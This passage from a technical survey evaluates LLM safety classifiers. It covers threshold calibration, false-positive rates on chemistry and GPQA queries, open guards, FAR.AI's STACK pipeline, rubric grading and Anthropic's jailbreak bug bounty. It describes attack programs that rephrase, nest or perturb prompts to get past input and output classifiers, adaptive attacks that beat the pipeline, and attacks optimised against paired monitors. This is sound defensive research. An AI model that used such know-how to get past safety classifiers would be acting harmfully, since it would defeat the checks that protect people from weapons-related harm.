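The WildChat row is the best guide to what real users would experience. Sharma and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find conversations about chemistry, kept those it identified with at least 99% confidence, and sampled 500 single-turn and 500 multi-turn ones. The classifiers nearly doubled the refusal rate on these conversations, from 3.6% for the guarded model alone to 7.0%.

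The 3.4% is based on 1,000 conversations, so its 95% interval runs from about 2.3% to 4.5%. The only criterion in the selection prompt was whether a conversation was about chemistry, not whether it was harmless, so a few of the 34 extra blocks may have been correct.

The GPQA figure is more alarming but less representative, since few users ask such hard questions. Those who do are mostly scientists and advanced students, whom an operator would particularly want to serve. At this rate, a chemist who asked ten such questions would have about a 95% chance of being blocked at least once, assuming blocks are independent.

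The unit of measurement can also make a rate look smaller. Cunningham and colleagues report the final system's 0.05% rate as a share of queries, whereas the 2025 test counted conversations. At 0.05% per query, a person who sends 200 queries a month would have roughly a 10% chance of being refused at least once that month, again assuming independence. In practice, the risk would be lower for most people and much higher for a few.

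None of the three published limits on the threshold search is specific to a subject, but a rebuild could add one that is, such as at most 2% added false positives on chemistry conversations. Meeting that limit may require a higher threshold for the whole system, which also lets more attacks through. It is therefore better to improve the scores first, for example by adding the affected subjects to the harmless constitution.

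### The settings that come with open guards

Many open guards return a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", which amounts to a threshold that the developers chose. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a guard with two settings. The guard labels borderline items "controversial", and the operator decides whether to treat them as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The better mode depends on the benchmark:

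| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, F1 on prompts | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |

The Qwen team attributes this to differences in policy, since Aegis labels more borderline prompts as harmful. With one mode throughout, this guard's average on English prompts falls from 90.0 to 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose). Both are slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an older guard with only one setting. The lower averages are more realistic, because an operator has to choose a mode before knowing what users will send. The comparison is still not quite fair, because PolyGuard might also improve with a better threshold.

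Neither mode corresponds to a chosen false-positive rate, so an operator who needs one still has to work from the probabilities behind the labels.

Default settings can be very strict. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, tested two popular guards on 100 harmful prompts, 100 ordinary harmless ones, and 100 harmless ones from OR-Bench that were chosen to look dangerous. They report the differences between the block rates, which imply these counts:

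| Guard, with its released verdicts | Harmful prompts blocked | Ordinary harmless prompts blocked | Dangerous-looking harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100 | 13 | 78 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81 | 1 | 10 |

WildGuard catches more harmful prompts than Llama Guard 3, but this may only mean that its developers chose a stricter operating point. With a lower threshold, Llama Guard 3 would catch more harmful prompts and block more harmless ones. We can't tell from the verdicts which guard would then be better.

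Both guards exceed 5% on the dangerous-looking prompts, but this doesn't show that they fail Anthropic's OR-Bench limit, because that limit applies to added false positives and Sharma and colleagues don't specify which part of OR-Bench they used. OR-Bench is also easier for a chemical weapons classifier, because most of the prompts concern other subjects, so a team building a general guard may find the 5% limit much harder to meet.

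*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, a 2024 study, found that guards' confidence often doesn't match how often they are right. A standard correction, temperature scaling, divides a model's raw scores by a constant. With two possible labels, this brings the probabilities closer to the guard's actual accuracy but doesn't change which of two texts scores higher, so it can't help a guard catch more attacks at a fixed false-positive rate. It matters more to operators who keep a default threshold or show the scores to human reviewers.

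Fitting the constant requires labelled examples that resemble the guard's real inputs, and the study points out that operators may not have any.

### Thresholds that fail on new traffic

A threshold that meets its target on one collection of harmless text can miss it badly on another. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Beyond AUROC* for detectors that read a model's internal states. They set thresholds to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a collection of tidy, purpose-written instructions, then applied them to real users' prompts from ToxicChat.

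A detector called MTK had a false-positive rate on ToxicChat of 23.6% with Llama 2, 11.6% with Llama 3, 27.2% with Mistral and 25.2% with Vicuna. On WildChat, it was 20.0% with Llama 2. A linear probe on Llama 2, the detector most like Anthropic's probe, flagged 19.8% of the ToxicChat prompts.

Sampling error can't explain these results, even though the thresholds came from only 200 Dolly prompts. At a 5% target, the margin of error for a sample that size is about three percentage points, and most of the misses were around fifteen points or more. Real users' prompts received higher scores than Dolly's tidy instructions did.

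WildChat worked better for Anthropic, probably because it also comes from real users. Generated harmless prompts tend to be tidy too, so a rebuild that uses them to set thresholds risks the larger error.

Tehabsim and colleagues then reset the thresholds using real users' prompts. This improved control of false positives, but at the new settings the detectors missed many of the jailbreaks in some families. A common summary score, AUROC, had hidden this because it averages performance over all thresholds, including ones that no operator would use. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the catch rate for each family at a low false-positive rate. In a rebuild, this would also show whether the pair of thresholds that scores best in the search does so by missing one kind of attack.

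*ConformalGuard* (2026) applies conformal prediction, a statistical method that guarantees a limit on the false positive rate, to a classifier for phishing messages. The method needs only harmless examples. It compares a new item's score with theirs and flags the item if very few of them score as high. With 5,000 examples and a 0.1% limit, the standard version flags an item only if at most four examples score as high. With fewer than 999 examples, it can't flag anything at that limit, because there are too few examples to support such a low rate.

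This method protects a small team from unlucky sampling, but its guarantee holds only if new harmless traffic resembles the examples. Thresholds set on Dolly with this method would therefore also have failed on ToxicChat.

Attacks can change while harmless traffic stays the same. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests how three released detectors of prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) perform when this happens. It sets each detector's threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate, freezes it, and then measures performance on different kinds of attack. Anyone testing a rebuild on unfamiliar jailbreaks should also freeze its thresholds first, because an operator can't readjust them for an attack nobody has seen yet.

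After deployment, an operator can watch for changes by running a second classifier alongside the first. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) recommends measuring how often the two disagree on harmless traffic, then raising an alert if disagreement stays above that level. This can reveal an attack that fools only one of them. The method is weaker against an attacker who knows about both classifiers. In a test of 20 cases, attacks optimised against both succeeded 55% of the time.

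## Whole open pipelines and how they were tested

Most open projects rebuild one part of Anthropic's system, but the parts have to work together to guard a model. The output classifier may still block the answer to an attack that gets past the input classifier, so separate scores for the two classifiers don't show how often an attacker gets a useful answer.

### The FAR.AI pipeline

The clearest example of a complete open pipeline comes from FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) describe an open-source pipeline inspired by Anthropic's, which they built because Anthropic's is proprietary. They regard their tests of the pipeline as their main contribution, rather than the pipeline itself.

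The guarded model is Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, run with its reasoning mode off. An input classifier gives each request a score between 0 and 1. If the score is below a threshold, Qwen writes an answer and an output classifier scores it. The user receives the answer only if that score is below the output classifier's threshold. Because the output classifier scores only complete answers, the pipeline can't stream text, but it also can't leak the start of an answer that it later blocks.

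As in Anthropic's 2025 design, the output classifier doesn't read the request, because McKenzie and colleagues thought a classifier that reads the attacker's words might be fooled by the same trick as the input classifier. Anthropic's exchange classifier reads both the request and the response, which gives it more context but exposes it to that risk. McKenzie and colleagues expect real pipelines to include a classifier of this kind to settle ambiguous cases.

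The best version of the pipeline uses Gemma 2 9B, an ordinary assistant model from Google, for both classifiers without further training. The team prompts the model to judge whether the text requests or provides dangerous information and to ignore any purpose the user claims. The prompt includes one harmful and one harmless example. The pipeline computes a score by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no", much as Anthropic's input classifier does. It also puts the text between tags that contain a random eight-character label, so a user who can't guess the label can't fake the closing tag. Anthropic's published template lacks this protection.

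The pipeline therefore copies Anthropic's architecture but not its training method. It has no constitution, generated examples, benign pool or rule against codes. Its results can show whether two open filters protect an open model, but they provide no evidence about data generated from a constitution.

Prompting avoids the need for training, but the pipeline takes a lot of computation to run. Every token of a request or answer passes through a 9-billion-parameter classifier as well as the 14-billion-parameter model it guards, which adds roughly 64% to the computation even if the server caches the instructions and examples.

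### Thresholds that refuse 15%

McKenzie and colleagues set the thresholds so that each pipeline refused 15% of a collection of harmless requests. They ran 4,000 of these requests through the input classifier, had Qwen answer them, and scored the answers. From the pairs of thresholds that kept total refusals within 15%, they chose the pair that brought the two classifiers' refusal rates closest together.

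This is simpler than Anthropic's search because it doesn't require a set of attacks. But it can't show whether pairing a stricter input classifier with a more lenient output classifier would catch more.

For the prompted Gemma classifiers, the thresholds were about 0.047 for requests and 0.011 for answers. The pipeline therefore blocks a request even when Gemma assigns "no" twenty times the probability of "yes", and it blocks an answer even when "no" is ninety times as likely. Using the same prompt but relying on the written "yes" or "no" would make the filter much more lenient.

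McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that a 15% refusal rate is impractically high for most applications and makes the test easier for the defender. Ordinary users might see fewer refusals, because some of the harmless requests in the test come from OR-Bench, whose prompts sound dangerous. The paper doesn't give results at a refusal rate low enough for a commercial chatbot, so it's unknown how much protection would remain at that rate.

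### Results against three fixed attacks

The team tested the pipeline with two sets of harmful questions. StrongREJECT has 313 questions on subjects such as illegal goods, violence and disinformation. ClearHarm's questions are about weapons and have no plausible innocent use.

The tests used three published attack programs to try to get answers. PAP rephrases a question persuasively (up to 40 tries per question), ReNeLLM rewrites it and places it inside another task (up to 200), and Best-of-N makes random changes to the text (up to 1,000). One success per question was enough. GPT-4o judged the answers, and only those with top marks for being both convincing and specific counted as successes.

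| Share of questions answered | No classifiers | Prompted Gemma 2 | ShieldGemma | Prompted Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, PAP | 65% | 12% | 24% | 33% |
| StrongREJECT, ReNeLLM | 76% | 0% | 2% | 20% |
| StrongREJECT, Best-of-N | 25% | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| ClearHarm, PAP | 99% | 0% | 13% | 1% |
| ClearHarm, ReNeLLM | 100% | 0% | 1% | 9% |
| ClearHarm, Best-of-N | 62% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

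The prompted Gemma classifiers did best in every row, with no successful attacks on ClearHarm. Against PAP, ShieldGemma was the best of the purpose-built guards on both sets and came second among the pipelines on StrongREJECT. Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard were much weaker on ClearHarm, which has the most dangerous questions. With any one of them in place, PAP still obtained answers to between 64% and 84% of those questions.

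A prompted Gemma model beat ShieldGemma, which is surprising because Google made ShieldGemma by fine-tuning the same model. Almost all of the difference comes from PAP. The harmful example in the classifier prompt is a question about poisons presented as an academic exercise. It closely resembles a PAP attack, so it may have helped the prompted classifiers. The example wasn't enough by itself, since Qwen3 received the same prompt and did worse than ShieldGemma on StrongREJECT.

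The comparison also puts some of the purpose-built guards at a disadvantage. Several were trained to classify a request and its answer together, but the team left the request blank when using them as output classifiers. Gemma's prompt includes a note that the request is hidden. A guard that did badly here might do better if it were also given the request.

The 12% on StrongREJECT may also overstate the danger. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that PAP does well there because many of the questions have both harmful and legitimate uses, so a persuasive rewording can look harmless.

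In a later test, the same team adapted its attack to the defences and succeeded on 71% of ClearHarm. The 0% result therefore applies only to attack programs that don't adapt to the classifiers.

### Astroware's two guards as a pipeline

Astroware's HaloGuard models form another open pipeline, one closer to Anthropic's training recipe. Both guards use the same constitution, so an operator can compare their verdicts on a conversation. According to Lenin and colleagues, the weekly attack programme also records which guard should have stopped each successful attack. That record would help a developer decide which guard to retrain.

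*HaloGuard 1.0* reports separate scores for its input and output guards. The smaller input guard misses 9.5% of harmful prompts, and the English output guard misses 19.5% of harmful answers. About 2% of attacks would get past both if their mistakes were unrelated, rising to 9.5% if every attack that fooled the input guard also fooled the output guard. The benchmarks can't show which figure is closer because they test the two guards on different items.

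Using both guards also increases false alarms. The input guard flags 4.3% of harmless prompts and the output guard flags 14.3% of harmless answers. If these errors were independent, the pipeline would flag about 18% of harmless exchanges. The rate should be lower in real traffic, because benchmarks contain many difficult harmless items. A test of the combined pipeline on ordinary conversations would be more useful to an operator than either guard's score.

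A brief search in December 2026 found these two pipelines with both an input and an output stage, but it was too limited to rule out others.

### Grading answers against a rubric

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used a more elaborate method than FAR.AI to decide whether an attack had worked. A model that agrees to help may still give a vague or useless answer, so they compared each answer with what a helpful-only model would have written.

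To build a rubric for a question, they took five answers from a helpful-only model. Another model extracted the key facts from each answer and grouped them by topic. They then kept only the topics that several answers shared. A graded answer earns one point for each topic it mentions, whichever of the listed facts it uses. The instructions favour specific technical details and exclude words from the question, so that an answer can't earn points by repeating the question.

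The school's ban on writing essays is a harmless example. A rubric for an essay on the causes of the First World War might have twelve topics, such as the alliance system, the naval race and the assassination in Sarajevo. A typical helpful-only answer covers about two-thirds of its rubric, or eight topics here. The bug bounty's pass mark was half of those eight, or four topics. The automated tests required a quarter of the eight, or two topics, but the answer also had to pass another model's check that it addressed the original question.

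Attackers can ask for answers in another language or a code, so the grading system has to decode them before scoring them. One model reads the attacker's prompt and writes decoding instructions, and another applies them to the answer. A separate check removes refusals.

The rubric's known weakness is that it gives high scores to long or generic answers. A timeline of European diplomacy from 1870 to 1914 would pass by mentioning at least four of the twelve topics, even though it would not be acceptable as an essay. Sharma and colleagues saw this in the bounty. One answer earned 5 of 12 points on a question about a particular toxin by describing general ways to extract compounds from plants. When they read high-scoring answers themselves, they found many that would not have helped anyone carry out the harmful task.

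For the bounty, this weakness mostly makes Anthropic's classifiers look worse than they were, because harmless answers count as successes. But rubrics can also undercount successes, since a correct answer that uses a different method from the five helpful-only answers may earn few points.

Developers of a rebuild can check for the weakness before running any attacks by asking the guarded model for long, harmless answers on the same subject and grading them. If many pass, the rubric is too generous, and the developers should remove the general topics or raise the pass mark.

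FAR.AI's grader doesn't award points for length, but it has no reference answer, so it scores answers on how convincing and specific they sound. A small model that confidently invents details could get full marks. Anthropic's rubric is better at detecting invented details, provided the helpful-only model's answer was correct.

### Automated attacks and paid attackers

When Sharma and colleagues built the automated attacks, they discarded any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. The held-out set of 5,681 attempts included some that Anthropic had designed to get past classifiers.

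They also checked the results for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single transformation that had obtained answers to all ten questions, and found none. This check requires no extra tests. A high overall block rate doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak, because a technique that always works could account for only a tiny share of the attempts.

The human test relied on people looking for techniques that Anthropic hadn't thought of. Anthropic invited 405 people from about 800 applications. Claude 3 Opus helped choose them by scoring applicants' answers for effort, skill and ethics. An estimated 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times.

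Anthropic described the system's architecture to the participants and gave them ten target questions. Payment rose with the number of questions answered. For most of the programme, participants could submit a jailbreak, learn which answers had passed, and try once more. A real attacker without expertise wouldn't get that feedback. But an answer qualified for payment if it had half the detail of a helpful-only model's answer, so participants had little reason to improve it further.

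Of the 113 reports, 28 were invalid, off topic or superseded, which left 85 to analyze. Even when Sharma and colleagues combined all of a person's reports, nobody answered more than six questions in full detail.

They used that best result to estimate how much the classifiers would hinder an attacker attempting a process with many steps. They assumed a 95% chance of completing a step with a fully detailed answer and a 50% chance with a half-detailed one. If the attacker gets full detail 60% of the time and half detail otherwise, the average chance per step is 77%. For a fifty-step process, the chance of finishing falls from about 1 in 13 with an unguarded model to about 1 in 470,000 with the classifiers. For a ten-step process, it falls only about eightfold.

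Sharma and colleagues present this as an illustration, and it shouldn't count as more than that. It treats the steps as independent, but a person could notice a failure and ask again. It also applies only while no universal jailbreak exists, because such a jailbreak would give the attacker full detail at every step.

McKenzie and colleagues argue that a time-limited red-teaming exercise like this may be a fair substitute for attackers of low or medium skill but could severely overestimate a system's security. Anthropic's later tests partly support this, since attackers eventually found universal jailbreaks for a system of the same type.

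### What an outside group can repeat

Rubric grading is the easiest part to copy because Sharma and colleagues printed the grading prompts. An outside group also needs a model that answers without refusing. If the guarded model is open, the natural choice is a version of it with its refusals removed. That version's limited knowledge matters less here than it would for training data, because the aim is to measure how much of the guarded model's own ability an attacker can recover. McKenzie and colleagues used a Qwen model with its refusals removed to rewrite prompts for one of their attacks.

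Grading one answer takes up to five model calls, so grading 5,681 answers would take at most about 28,000 calls, or roughly $570 at an assumed two cents each. The need to keep rubrics secret is a bigger obstacle than the cost, because a rubric for a weapons question lists the important parts of a correct answer. A responsible project can't publish it, so other people can't check the scores.

Building a substitute for the 5,681 unreleased attempts mainly takes working time, but the new set won't include the attacks Anthropic's testers invented.

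Human testing is the hardest part to repeat. Anthropic paid participants $95,000, or about $20 for each of the 4,720 hours it estimates they spent (about $13 to $29 across the range of that estimate). The hourly figure excludes staff, computing and any fee to HackerOne, and it averages over all participants, many of whom earned nothing. A group that hired experienced attackers by the hour would probably pay much more.

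A weaker system could also cost more in bounties. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and no one earned the full reward, which required getting the model to answer all ten questions. If ten people broke a rebuild in the first week, the same offer could cost $150,000. A small group should cap total payouts in advance and end the bounty program once someone finds a universal jailbreak, since it will have to fix the system anyway.

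If a group pays $8,000 for 400 hours of testing at $20 an hour and nobody finds a universal jailbreak, it can be 95% confident that the discovery rate is below about one per 133 hours, assuming discoveries come at a constant average rate. The same calculation for Anthropic's bounty, using its low estimate of the hours, gives about one per 1,080 hours. In practice attackers learn as they go, so the early hours are less informative than this suggests. Ten people working for 40 hours each would be a better test than 100 people working for four hours each, because the jailbreaks found in Anthropic's later programme took 27 hours on average.

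### Why success rates don't compare

The tests differ too much to support a ranking of FAR.AI's 0%, the rate of nearly 5% in Anthropic's automated tests, and the bounty's lack of a universal jailbreak.

| | FAR.AI | Anthropic, automated | Anthropic, bug bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | StrongREJECT and ClearHarm | ten on chemical weapons | ten on CBRN weapons |
| Guarded model | Qwen3-14B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
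| Attackers | three fixed programs | combinations of known techniques | 183 active people |
| Answer counts if | it sounds fully convincing and specific | it covers a quarter of the usual topics | it covers half of the usual topics |
| Result counts | questions | attempts | questions per report |
| Harmless text refused | 15% of a test set | 0.38 points more on Claude.ai | about 44% of Claude.ai traffic |

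Counting successes per attempt or per question can greatly change a result. If a filter lets through 1% of attempts at random, the attack success rate would be 1% on Anthropic's automated test, but about 33% on a test that allows 40 tries per question and needs only one to succeed. By this measure, FAR.AI's 0% is more impressive than it looks.

Test results also depend on which questions are chosen. In Anthropic's bounty, only four reports included an answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 included an answer to the easiest. Two groups could test the same classifiers with ten questions each on the same subject and get very different results.

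Guarded models differ in knowledge and writing style. A small model may fail to give a dangerous answer because it lacks the knowledge, which makes its filter look effective. It may also be unable to interpret the attack. McKenzie and colleagues reduced the random changes in Best-of-N because their models had trouble reading the altered text. Because the rubric is biased towards length, a wordy guarded model also earns more points than a concise one behind the same filter.

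Even Anthropic's own results on its two test sets can't be compared directly. Without classifiers, 86% of the automated attacks worked on a safety-trained Claude, but only about 14% of the replayed human prompts did. The automated set contains only prompts that work on a helpful-only model, whereas most of the human prompts failed even on that model. A success rate of 5% on the automated set and 0.5% on the human set therefore doesn't mean that the classifiers were ten times better at stopping people than at stopping automated attacks.

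In its summary of the 2025 paper, Anthropic nevertheless claims that the updated version "achieved similar robustness on synthetic evaluations" to the prototype that people attacked. The replay of human prompts is better evidence for that claim, because the improved method did better on them than the prototype with the same constitution. But people wrote those prompts to beat the prototype, so the replay doesn't show how well they would have done against the updated version.

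Cunningham and colleagues report the 2026 results in yet another unit, serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries. There is no such figure for the bounty or for FAR.AI's pipeline.

Comparisons within one paper are more reliable than comparisons across papers. McKenzie and colleagues tested every open guard with the same guarded model, questions, attacks, grader and refusal rate, so their ranking is informative despite the blank requests. Sharma and colleagues compared their classifiers with prompted Claude models, and Astroware compared its guards with other open ones. None of these comparisons includes both an open guard and Anthropic's classifiers.

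Outsiders can't easily fill that gap, because a request blocked by Claude may reflect the model's own training as well as the classifiers, and they can't put Anthropic's classifiers around another model. FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute have attacked versions of both kinds of system. Cunningham and colleagues thank them for testing the 2026 design, but the acknowledgement doesn't include their findings. Anthropic could fill the gap by running the open guards around Claude on its private attack set, with thresholds adjusted so that they refuse the same share of harmless traffic as its own classifiers do.
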